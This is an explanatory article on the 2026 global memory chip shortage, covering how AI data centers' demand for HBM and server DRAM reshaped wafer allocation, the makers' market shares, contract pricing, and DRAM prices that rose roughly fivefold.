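# The Global Memory Chip Shortage of 2026 and the AI Data Centers Behind It

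## Memory chips and how they are bought and sold

The memory chip shortage of 2026 is a worldwide shortfall of the chips that hold data in phones, computers, cars and data centers. It came to wide attention in February 2026. In *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*, Mochizuki (2026) reported that Tesla, Apple and about a dozen other large companies had signaled since the start of the year that a lack of DRAM, the working memory in almost every electronic device, would limit production. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned of thinner margins on the iPhone. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, cited memory when it gave a weak profit outlook, and its shares had their worst fall in nearly four years. The construction of AI data centers was behind the shortage. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending on these centers from $217 billion in 2024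 to about $360 billion in 2025, and were expected to spend an estimated $650 billion in 2026. The AI accelerators they were buying (processors built to train or run AI models) come with very large amounts of memory.

### What the chips do

About a third of the phones on sale in 2023 had at least 8 gigabytes of DRAM (dynamic random access memory) and 256 gigabytes of NAND flash, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). NAND flash stores the phone's photos, apps and operating system. It keeps them even when the battery is flat, because each cell traps its electric charge behind an insulating layer. DRAM holds whatever the phone is working on at the moment. When the owner opens a photo, the phone copies it from flash into DRAM, where the processor can reach it far more quickly. A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a tiny capacitor that leaks, so the chip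 has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off.

An AI server uses NAND flash, conventional DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Solid-state drives, which contain NAND flash, store the AI model and the documents it draws on. Conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, serves the ordinary processors that run the machine. HBM consists of DRAM chips in stacks of eight or twelve, with vertical connections running through the silicon, and it sits beside each accelerator. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system, contains 72 of the company's Blackwell accelerators. HBM has to be fast because a language model consists of billions of numbers, and an accelerator must read through a large part of them at every step of writing an answer. With slower memory, it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

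Each Blackwell GPU comes with 192 gigabytes of memory, and Mochizuki puts the whole NVL72 system at 13.4 terabytes, enough for a thousand high-end smartphones. The same amount would supply about 1,700 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

### Wafers, bits and production lines

Memory makers produce chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into individual chips. They state a factory's capacity in wafers per month, but buyers care about bits, and bit output can change even when the number of wafers doesn't. Bit output is the number of wafers times the working chips per wafer times the bits per chip. Every couple of years, a maker introduces a new process generation, which shrinks the DRAM cell to fit more bits on a wafer. Micron calls its recent DRAM generations 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma. NAND makers increase the bits per wafer mainly by stacking more layers of cells, and Micron's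 NAND in 2023 had 176 or 232 layers.

Newer generations of memory chips take more manufacturing steps, so the same set of machines finishes fewer wafers. If a maker's wafer output falls by 30%, it needs about 43% more bits on each wafer to produce the same total number of bits.

In a shortage, wafer and bit counts are poor guides to revenue. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that the NAND industry shipped only 6% more bits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The average price per bit rose by about 16%, and the two increases together raised revenue by 23%. Record sales in this market are therefore not proof of rising supply.

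Server DRAM, phone DRAM and the chips inside HBM all use the same basic cell and share most of their manufacturing steps, so a maker can switch wafers among them fairly easily, although HBM needs extra equipment for the vertical connections and stacking. HBM also uses more wafer area per bit. The wafers come from a common pool whose size is fixed in any given year, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, so making more HBM means making less of the other DRAM.

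Switching production between DRAM and NAND is harder. The main difficulty in making DRAM is printing extremely fine patterns, for which Micron planned to use extreme ultraviolet light in its 1-gamma generation. NAND makers must deposit hundreds of even layers and then etch deep, narrow holes through all of them. The two need different mixes of machines, so to turn a NAND line into a DRAM line, a maker has to clear out the cleanroom (the dust-free production hall) and re-equip it.

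Makers will shift capacity from one product to another if the price gap is wide enough. TrendForce is a Taipei research firm whose price and market-share figures much of the industry uses. Its *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* lists cleanroom space taken from other product lines among the sources of new DRAM capacity, though it expects only a modest gain in wafers. Such shifts hurt NAND buyers. In *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*, 박 (2026) reported in December 2026 that the shift of capacity toward DRAM and HBM was limiting the growth of NAND supply.

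### The makers

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Together they took just over 90% of world DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung had 36% and SK Hynix 32.1%, according to TrendForce figures reported by the trade publication I-Connect007. Micron had 22.4%, according to Evertiq (2026), another trade outlet. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026, from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

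| Company | Home | Share of DRAM revenue, Q1 2026 | Share, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 38.5% | 39.4% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 28.8% | 24.9% |
| Micron | United States | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| CXMT | China | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PSMC | Taiwan | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Others | | 0.5% | 0.5% |

By the third quarter, the big three's share had fallen to 87.1%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). CXMT is the only sizable challenger. The Taiwanese firms mostly make older types of DRAM, which the three leaders have been abandoning as they move to newer processes. Making these older types has been a good business during the shortage.

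The NAND market is less concentrated. By Choi's count, Samsung had 28% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 19%, Kioxia of Japan 15%, and YMTC of China 13%. The other large suppliers are Micron and the American company SanDisk.

### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Most memory is sold under contract. PC and phone brands, server makers and cloud providers (companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centers) negotiate privately with the memory makers, usually once a quarter. Phone memory prices vary with the customer relationship, the volume and the state of the market. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, surveys buyers and sellers of phone memory and publishes only a high, a low and an average. The "contract price" in a news story is therefore an estimate drawn from many confidential deals, and a small phone brand may well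 be paying more than the reported price.

Fast price changes can disrupt the quarterly schedule, because whichever side expects prices to move in its favor wants shorter deals. In late 2018, as prices fell, some buyers and sellers switched to monthly deals, and some contract prices dropped twice in November, which TrendForce's *Prices for Some Contracts Adjusted Downward Twice in 4Q18* (2018) called very rare. In early 2026, the pressure came from sellers. A manager at a laptop maker told Mochizuki that Samsung had begun reviewing supply contracts about every quarter, instead of generally once a year.

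The spot market, where companies buy chips for immediate delivery, is much smaller than the contract market. DRAMeXchange lists its main participants as memory makers, device makers, distributors, brokers and module makers, which are firms that mount chips on circuit boards and sell them as memory sticks. Spot prices change daily and respond quickly to news, but they can be misleading. I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* reports that in July 2019 contract prices fell by more than 10%, while spot prices jumped because Japan had restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea and traders were short of stock. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) recorded the reverse in March 2026, when weak retail sales pulled spot prices down while contract prices kept rising sharply. Cheaper memory sticks that spring therefore reflected weak retail demand and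 were little evidence that the shortage was ending.

A long-term agreement covers a year or more and often includes volume commitments, price limits or prepayment. In a shortage, buyers want one mainly because it gives them priority for supply. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) reported that at the end of 2025 makers were giving priority to strategic customers with a good record on such agreements, and that some makers had cut off particular buyers. Those buyers had to turn to module makers and pay more. By March 2026, PC brands were negotiating agreements that might require payment in advance.

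TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that long-term agreements were spreading among large buyers and suggested they might dampen the market's swings. Later figures offer some support for this. Evertiq reported that price ceilings in these agreements covered nearly half of the volume bought by the end of 2026, and that TrendForce cited the ceilings as one reason price increases were slowing. But the ceilings protect only the companies that have them. North American cloud providers signed multi-year agreements and then ordered server memory beyond what those agreements covered, and the extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

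### Shortage and glut

Memory has gone through booms and busts for as long as the industry has existed. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Roytburg that makers race to add capacity while prices are high, the new capacity arrives all at once, and prices crash. Much of the problem comes from how long factories take to build. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A maker that decides to build when prices peak may start production when they are at their lowest. Since most of the cost is sunk by then, it makes sense to keep the factory running even at poor prices, which prolongs the glut.

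The opposite mistake is to stop building in a slump. Shih recalled talking to a memory company executive about three years earlier, when the industry was losing money. The executive was waiting for the right moment to break ground, but Shih said the right time to start would have been then.

That slump began in 2022. Phone and PC makers had stocked up on chips during the pandemic, when people were buying devices to use at home. Then inflation rose, shoppers cut back, and the device makers used the chips they had stored instead of buying more. Reuters' *Samsung to cut chip output to ride out downturn; shares rally* (2023) reported that memory prices fell by about 70% in nine months. In December 2022 Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) described the worst imbalance between supply and demand in 13 years.

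SK Hynix reported its first quarterly operating loss in ten years in February 2023 and confirmed that it would cut that year's investment by more than half, from 19 trillion won in 2022 (Park, 2023). It lost 7.73 trillion won over the whole of 2023 (SK Hynix, 2024). DW's *Samsung records lowest quarterly profit in 14 years* (2023) reported that Samsung's chip division lost 4.58 trillion won (about $3.3 billion) in the first quarter of 2023, its first loss since 2009. Micron wrote down the value of its unsold chips by $1.4 billion in a single quarter. Without the write-down, it would have been holding 235 days of inventory.

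All three cut production. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) reported in March 2023 that the company was starting about 25% fewer wafers and would cut the year's investment by more than 40%. Samsung waited until April to promise a "meaningful" reduction in production. Neither its officials nor analysts could remember it announcing such a cut before. Samsung did, however, keep spending on cleanrooms and research.

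A chipmaker can reverse an output cut by switching idle machines back on, but Micron's cut was harder to reverse. By September 2023, its wafer starts were nearly 30% below their 2022 peak, and it had moved some of the idle machines to its newest processes, which need more steps per wafer. Micron told investors that this loss of capacity was structural and that wafer starts would stay well below 2022 levels "for the foreseeable future." It assumed that its rivals had lost capacity in a similar way. Micron still had idle lines for older kinds of chip and expected them to stay idle well into 2024, but it already expected demand for chips made on the newest processes to exceed supply.

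Memory makers partly foresaw the demand from AI. In March 2023 Micron told investors that an AI server could contain eight times as much DRAM as a regular one, and in September it warned that HBM would reduce the supply of other memory. But it planned to raise total investment only slightly in the next fiscal year and to spend less on production equipment, even while putting more money into HBM. SK Hynix likewise said in January 2024 that it would keep any increase in investment to a minimum. This caution was sensible for companies that had just lost billions, but it left them with little to spare when the cloud providers came back for far more memory than anyone had planned to make.

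### Timeline, 2023 to February 2026

- 1 February 2023: SK Hynix reported its first quarterly operating loss in ten years and confirmed deep investment cuts.
- 28 March 2023: Micron announced that it had cut wafer starts by about a quarter.
- 7 April 2023: Samsung, the largest maker, joined the production cuts.
- 27 September 2023: Micron said that prices had reached bottom and that its lost wafer capacity would not soon return.
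- 25 January 2024: SK Hynix reported its first quarterly profit in a year, helped by demand for AI servers.
- October 2025: OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centers. The reported volume, up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, equals roughly 40% of world output according to CSIS.
- 26 November 2025: TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 45–50% in a single quarter.
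- February 2026: Executives across the electronics industry warned that the shortage was raising their costs and limiting production.

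## How memory for AI accelerators displaced ordinary memory

AI accelerators need HBM, which takes about three times as many wafers to produce as the same number of bits of DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory. Micron gave this three-to-one trade ratio in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) in December 2025, and expected it to rise with each new generation of HBM. The shift of wafers to HBM is the usual explanation for the shortage, and it did leave less memory for everyone else, but it alone can't account for prices that nearly doubled in three months.

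### How makers build HBM

HBM uses the same kind of memory cells as other DRAM, but each die (the piece of silicon that becomes one chip) also needs room for thousands of vertical connections and the circuits that drive them. A stack of HBM exchanges data with the accelerator over 1,024 lines at once, or 2,048 in HBM4, the generation that went into volume production in 2026. An ordinary PC memory module has 64. The extra connections make HBM dies larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

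Next, the maker etches narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with metal and grinds the wafer down from the back until the metal shows. The dies may be 30 micrometers thick, less than half the width of a typical human hair. The maker tests them, cuts them apart and stacks eight or twelve on top of a base die, which manages the data going in and out. Tiny metal bumps join each layer to the next. The finished stack goes beside the accelerator on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring.

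Every manufacturing step spoils some chips, and stacking increases the losses because one bad layer or joint can ruin all the other layers in a stack. In an ordinary memory module, the maker loses only the bad chip. If 98% of layers went on correctly, about 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78% of twelve-layer stacks.

TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put HBM yields, the share of output that works, at around 50–60% and estimated that HBM took up 60% more wafer area than other DRAM products. Together, these figures imply that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as conventional DRAM for the same working output (1.6 divided by a 55% yield is 2.9). This assumes that every conventional die works. If a tenth of them fail, the ratio drops to 2.6.

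Larger dies and the poor early yields of each new generation keep the ratio from falling, even though yields usually improve as a product matures. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put the ratio above three in May 2026 and said it was still rising from one generation to the next (Otto, 2026, *Micron*). By November, Sean (2026) was reporting a range of three to four in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

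A high trade ratio helps Micron persuade investors that memory supply will stay tight, so an outside check is useful. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated HBM's share of both wafers and bits. The ratio in the last column is HBM's wafers per bit divided by conventional DRAM's.

| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
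|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The shares are rounded, so the ratios are rough, and the 2025 figure could be from 2.3 to 2.8. Still, Micron's ratio of three to one looks about right for 2026, perhaps a little high.

An Nvidia NVL72 rack contains 13.4 terabytes of HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, the same wafers could have made about 40 terabytes of it, enough for three thousand high-end phones.

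### What the shift to HBM took away

TrendForce estimated early in 2026 that HBM would take 23% of the year's DRAM wafer output, up from 19% in 2025, as Mochizuki reported. If the industry processed 100 wafers in each year, the number left for conventional memory would fall from 81 to 77, or about 5%. If an HBM wafer holds a third as many bits as a conventional wafer, total bit output would also fall, by about 3%.

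| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for HBM | 19 | 23 | +21% |
| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 81 | 77 | −5% |
| Bits of HBM | 6.3 | 7.7 | +21% |
| Bits of conventional DRAM | 81 | 77 | −5% |
| Total bits | 87.3 | 84.7 | −3% |

Moving four of every hundred wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM cuts conventional DRAM output by about 5%, and the industry makes 3% fewer bits in total from the same number of wafers. The true loss may have been slightly larger, because HBM competes for the newest production lines, which fit the most bits on a wafer. In 2024 TrendForce expected HBM to take 35% of the wafers on those lines by the end of the year. Since those lines handled about 40% of all DRAM wafers, HBM's share of the total would have been about 14%.

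If HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% to 30% in 2027, as TrendForce forecast, conventional DRAM would lose 10% by the same arithmetic, twice the loss of 2026. Samsung executive vice president Kim Taewoo similarly said that HBM would take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%, according to 卜 (2026) in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*. The same article cites industry estimates that Samsung's own HBM production would grow from about 180,000 wafers a month to about 250,000.

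When HBM's share of wafers rises from 20% to 30%, conventional DRAM falls from 80 of every 100 wafers to 70, a loss of 12.5%. One suggestion is that the loss could be two or three times the change in HBM's share because HBM needs so many wafers, but this counts the trade ratio twice. The ratio determines how many wafers a given amount of HBM needs, and those wafers are already included in the 30%.

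GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated early in 2026 that supply fell short of demand by 4% for DRAM and 3% for NAND. Mochizuki noted that the true gaps were probably larger, since the estimates left out the low stocks in some industries. In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the DRAM shortfall for the year at only 1–2%. The industry therefore gave up about as many bits by moving wafers to HBM as it was short of, so the usual explanation appears to account for the whole shortage.

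The match is less impressive than it seems, because the gap between supply and demand depends on the price. When memory gets more expensive, some buyers give up or make do with less, which lowers the demand figures. A shortfall of 1–2% during a huge price rise is therefore what remained after higher prices had already removed most of the excess demand. It doesn't measure how much memory people would have bought at early 2025 prices.

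### Why demand must have grown too

A 5% cut in the supply of conventional DRAM could have doubled its price only if the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%, were about −0.07. Buyers would then purchase only 5% less memory when its price doubled. At an elasticity of −0.3, which is still low, the same cut would raise the price by about 18%. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

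An elasticity of −0.07 is possible over a single quarter, because nobody can ship a phone without memory and redesigning one to use less takes time. A better objection to the usual explanation is that the supply of conventional DRAM almost certainly didn't fall. The example above holds the number of wafers and the technology fixed to isolate the effect of HBM. But makers get more bits from each wafer as they move to newer processes, and Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by around 20% in 2026. If HBM went from 8% to 9% of the bits shipped, conventional DRAM still grew by about 19%. Had HBM kept its 2025 share of the wafers, conventional DRAM would have grown by about 25%.

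On these figures, the shift to HBM reduced the growth in conventional DRAM supply by about a quarter. Supply still grew by almost a fifth, so prices would not have doubled unless demand had grown much faster. At the old price, buyers must have wanted about 25% more conventional DRAM than the year before if the elasticity was −0.07, or about 46% more if it was −0.3.

Servers account for much of this. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast in October 2025 that server shipments would grow by around 4% in 2026. TrendForce also predicted that month that each server would contain more memory. By July 2026 it had raised its estimate of the year's shipment growth to 17%, which means about an eighth more servers than it had expected. Micron also raised its estimates for 2025. Within one quarter, its estimate of server growth rose from 10% to the high teens,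 and its estimate of growth in DRAM demand rose from the high teens to the low twenties.

Many of these were ordinary servers without accelerators. Training a model keeps accelerators busy for weeks on a single job. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, also takes a good deal of everyday computing, such as receiving requests, fetching documents and keeping track of conversations. AI agents add to this work because they also run programs, search the web and query databases. This work runs on general-purpose processors, or CPUs, with conventional DRAM. In June 2026 TrendForce reported that cloud providers were shifting priority from AI servers to general-purpose ones as the emphasis moved from training to inference. They were also buying server modules in a wider range of sizes.

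TechInsights found that data centers were moving from about one CPU for every four accelerators toward one CPU for each. At that ratio, a data center with 1,000 accelerators would need 1,000 CPUs instead of 250, each with its own memory. Most data centers in 2026 were probably still far from one-to-one, but even a partial shift adds a lot of server DRAM that can't be predicted from the number of accelerators alone.

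Some of the demand came from stockpiling. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) described large cloud providers adding to their reserves of server DRAM from the third quarter of 2025 and planning their purchases for the next two years. Memory bought for reserves raises prices as much as memory bought for immediate use, but companies can stop stockpiling at any time, so this part of the demand could disappear quickly.

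TrendForce found that in the second quarter of 2026, memory makers reserved most of their additional output for large server modules, which left less for PC and phone makers. HBM production had already reduced the supply for ordinary devices by using some of the wafers, and servers then took most of the growth in conventional DRAM.

### Conventional DRAM becomes the better business

Makers had moved into HBM because it sold for much more than conventional DRAM. In September 2025 analysts put Micron's average HBM price at almost four times that of conventional DRAM, according to S&P Global (2025). TrendForce estimated that HBM3e, the main generation at the time, cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of that year. With a trade ratio of three, a wafer of HBM brings in more revenue than a wafer of conventional DRAM if HBM sells for more than three times as much per bit.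 At four times the price per bit, the HBM wafer brings in a third more.

In October 2025 TrendForce predicted that this would soon reverse, with DDR5 becoming more profitable than HBM3e from the first quarter of 2026. It later estimated that a wafer of 64-gigabyte server modules did bring in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM that quarter.

The cause was largely bad timing. Buyers and sellers agree on HBM prices for a year at a time, while most conventional DRAM is repriced every quarter. Nvidia opened talks about 2026 in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and early prices were well below those of 2025. A few months later, conventional DRAM prices rose sharply. In December, TrendForce expected that makers could renegotiate some of these deals and that HBM3e prices would end up slightly higher in 2026. But HBM prices fell, partly because HBM3e got cheaper and partly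 because the more expensive HBM4 arrived late, according to Counterpoint Research figures published in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026).

TechInsights found that by the second quarter of 2026, HBM was selling at close to the same price per bit as conventional DRAM but cost roughly three times as much to make. That made HBM much less profitable for memory makers. If, for illustration, a gigabit of conventional DRAM sold for $1 and cost 20 cents to make, a gigabit of HBM would sell for about $1 and cost 60 cents. The profit would be 80 cents on the conventional DRAM and about 40 cents on the HBM. Since the wafer area needed for one gigabit of HBM yields three gigabits of conventional DRAM, a maker could use that area to earn $2.40 from conventional DRAM or about 40 cents from HBM.

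This affected SK Hynix more than its rivals because it depended most on HBM. Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix's share of the DRAM market fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later. Long-term agreements signed before the biggest price rises also held it back. Its DRAM revenue still more than tripled over the same year, but Samsung and Micron grew faster because they had more conventional DRAM to sell.

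### Why makers kept making HBM

Memory makers did shift some capacity back to conventional DRAM, which earned much more per wafer. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that some were moving capacity toward DDR5. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, June 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of its lines to HBM4 and giving more capacity to conventional products. TrendForce still expected HBM's share of wafers to rise from 18% to 22% over the year.

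Contracts limited how much capacity the makers could move away from HBM. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Samsung and SK Hynix also had commitments, and in July 2026 they were reportedly honoring them while shifting whatever capacity they could to server DRAM and other conventional products (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*).

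A maker that let Nvidia down would also have put its future business at risk. Every new generation of HBM must pass the customer's tests before going into an accelerator, and a supplier that falls behind may miss much of that accelerator's production run. Micron was already working with customers on custom versions of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, and its management said customers were willing to pay extra for them. Risking this business for a few quarters of higher profit on ordinary DRAM would have made little sense, particularly for companies that had lost billions on ordinary DRAM in 2023.

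Memory makers expected to charge far more for HBM in 2027. Ordinary memory was now so profitable that they could demand a high price to keep making HBM, and TrendForce expected them to divide their wafers between the two according to the outcome of price negotiations. In September it forecast that the average HBM price would rise by 121% in 2027, 박 (2026) reported in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Sean put the increase at 122%, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. Part of the increase reflects the higher cost of making HBM4, memory industry sources told Han (2026) in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*.

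Even a 121% price rise may not bring HBM's revenue per wafer level with that of conventional DRAM. HBM started from about the same price per bit, so the rise would take it to 2.2 times the conventional price, and only if the conventional price stayed the same. To match the revenue from a conventional wafer, HBM needs about three times the price. In October 2026, after SK Hynix had settled its HBM prices and volumes for 2027, its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said that the gap in profitability with conventional DRAM would narrow meaningfully, but not that it would close (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

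So expected prices for 2027 are probably only part of the reason. The makers also seem to have been betting on longer-term returns from HBM. TechInsights expected HBM to regain its premium and extend it through the rest of the decade. SK Hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将“大幅增加”*). KB Securities estimated that commitments covered all the HBM that Samsung expected to make in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output*).

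By the second half of 2026, the shortage was affecting HBM too. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) found that the lack of DRAM wafers would limit HBM production. It expected HBM output to grow by 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand. Nvidia had planned twelve-layer HBM stacks for Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in 2027, but was now also considering eight-layer stacks.

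Shorter stacks spread the same dies over more accelerators. For example, 96 dies make eight stacks of twelve or twelve stacks of eight. Shorter stacks cost about 10–20% more per bit because each stack still needs its own base die. Nvidia, whose accelerators had done much to cause the shortage, was also changing its designs to cope with it. It had halved the amount of low-power DRAM, the kind found in phones, on a module for its next system, Vera Rubin, because it expected that memory to stay scarce through 2027.

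### How NAND ran short

NAND flash has no equivalent of HBM. A data center drive uses much the same flash chips as a phone or a laptop, so selling to a cloud provider instead of a phone brand doesn't take more wafers per bit. The trade ratio therefore can't explain the 3% gap that GF Securities found in NAND. Demand from data centers rose sharply after makers had spent years holding back.

NAND was still a poor business in September 2025. S&P Global's preview of Micron's results for the summer quarter forecast a 1% fall in NAND revenue from a year earlier. Makers had cut output in the slump of 2023, and with prices still weak they had little reason to build new lines. But for the quarter that ended in November, Micron reported record NAND revenue, up 22% from a year earlier, and said its NAND prices had risen by a mid-teens percentage since the previous quarter.

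Data center drives were a major reason for this. They and other data center flash brought Micron more than $1 billion that quarter, over a third of its NAND revenue. Several large cloud providers were about to start testing its 122- and 245-terabyte drives. A 245-terabyte drive has as much flash as about 950 phones with 256 gigabytes each, so a few thousand of these drives use as much NAND as a fairly successful phone model. Micron raised its estimate of NAND demand growth in 2025 from a low-to-mid-teens percentage to the high teens, and it expected limited supply to hold back shipments in 2026.

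NAND makers responded to the shortage in 2026 mostly by moving to newer processes with more layers of cells, and built little new capacity. TrendForce found that they prioritized data center drives because consumer products earned them less. Some also gave cleanroom space to DRAM, so HBM indirectly reduced NAND supply.

It is unclear how much the 2023 cuts contributed to the shortage. Micron warned at the time that its lost wafer capacity would not soon return, but two years is long enough to re-equip a production line if memory prices justify the investment. Prices were too low until late 2025, and the investment that makers skipped in those years probably mattered more than the cuts themselves. New NAND factories were due to add substantial output in 2027, and TrendForce expected the NAND shortage to ease in the second half of that year while DRAM stayed short.

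## How far memory prices rose, and who gained

If TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter holds, large buyers will be paying about six times as much for conventional DRAM at the end of 2026 as they did in the third quarter of 2025. This figure comes from compounding TrendForce's quarterly changes in contract prices. The makers' revenue per bit of DRAM rose less, to between 3.9 and 4.5 times its year-earlier level by the third quarter of 2026. Since a chip costs no more to make when its price goes up, most of that increase was profit.

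### Five quarters of DRAM contract prices

The table shows TrendForce's figures for the percentage change in conventional DRAM contract prices from one quarter to the next, with forecasts and outcomes in separate columns. The revenue column covers all DRAM, including HBM.

| Quarter | Forecasts | Outcome | Change in DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% (October), then 45–50% (November) | 45–50% | +29.4% |
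| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% (2 February) | 93–98% | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (31 March) | No figure in TrendForce's results | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (July) | 13–18% (October estimate) | +24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (October) | Quarter still in progress | |

TrendForce's forecasts were repeatedly too low while prices were accelerating. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) attributed the February revision partly to stronger-than-expected PC sales in late 2025, which left even the largest PC brands short of DRAM. Cloud providers and server makers were also bidding against one another for a limited supply. A buyer who budgeted on the first forecast for each of the first two quarters would have expected prices to rise by a total of 67–81%. Prices rose by 180–197%, based on the outcomes in TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026)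 and Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge*.

Each rise applies to the price after the previous rise, so the changes multiply. The lower ends of the ranges give 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10, or 5.5 times the price in the third quarter of 2025. The upper ends give 6.6 times. Without the forecast for the last quarter of 2026, the range is 5.0 to 5.7 times.

The increases slowed sharply in the summer. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gave two main reasons: PC and phone makers could afford little more, and long-term agreements now governed some server purchases. The slowdown was milder in dollars than in percentage terms. By then the price was about 4.6 times its starting level, so a further 15% rise added about 70% of the original price, more than the increase in the last quarter of 2025.

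According to TrendForce, revenue rose by 59.5% in the second quarter while shipments grew only modestly. If shipments grew by 3%, revenue per bit rose by about 55%. HBM prices lagged, so conventional DRAM prices must have risen somewhat more than 55%, which fits the forecast of 58–63% in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026).

TrendForce's third-quarter estimate may be too low. The chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese module maker, said memory makers had told customers to expect DRAM increases of 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). Module makers generally pay more than the largest buyers, so his figure is probably high for the market as a whole. But Barclays data in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, published in November, also showed contract prices up 20% for DDR5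 and 24% for the older DDR4 over the previous three months. If conventional DRAM rose by 20% in the third quarter, the lower estimate for the full five quarters would go from 5.5 times to 5.8.

### Checking the prices against revenue

DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times as high, and revenue per bit about 4.5 times as high. TrendForce's figures show nearly the same revenue growth, a 4.65-fold increase from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (StorageNewsletter, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Says TrendForce*) to $192.6 billion a year later.

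The shipment figure is less certain, because Counterpoint's 4% may be growth since the previous quarter. If shipments were instead 20% higher than a year earlier, in line with Micron's forecast for 2026, revenue per bit rose 3.9 times.

Either way, revenue per bit rose less than conventional contract prices, which went up 5.0 to 5.7 times over the same year. This is mainly because HBM prices, which are set yearly, did not surge with those of other DRAM.

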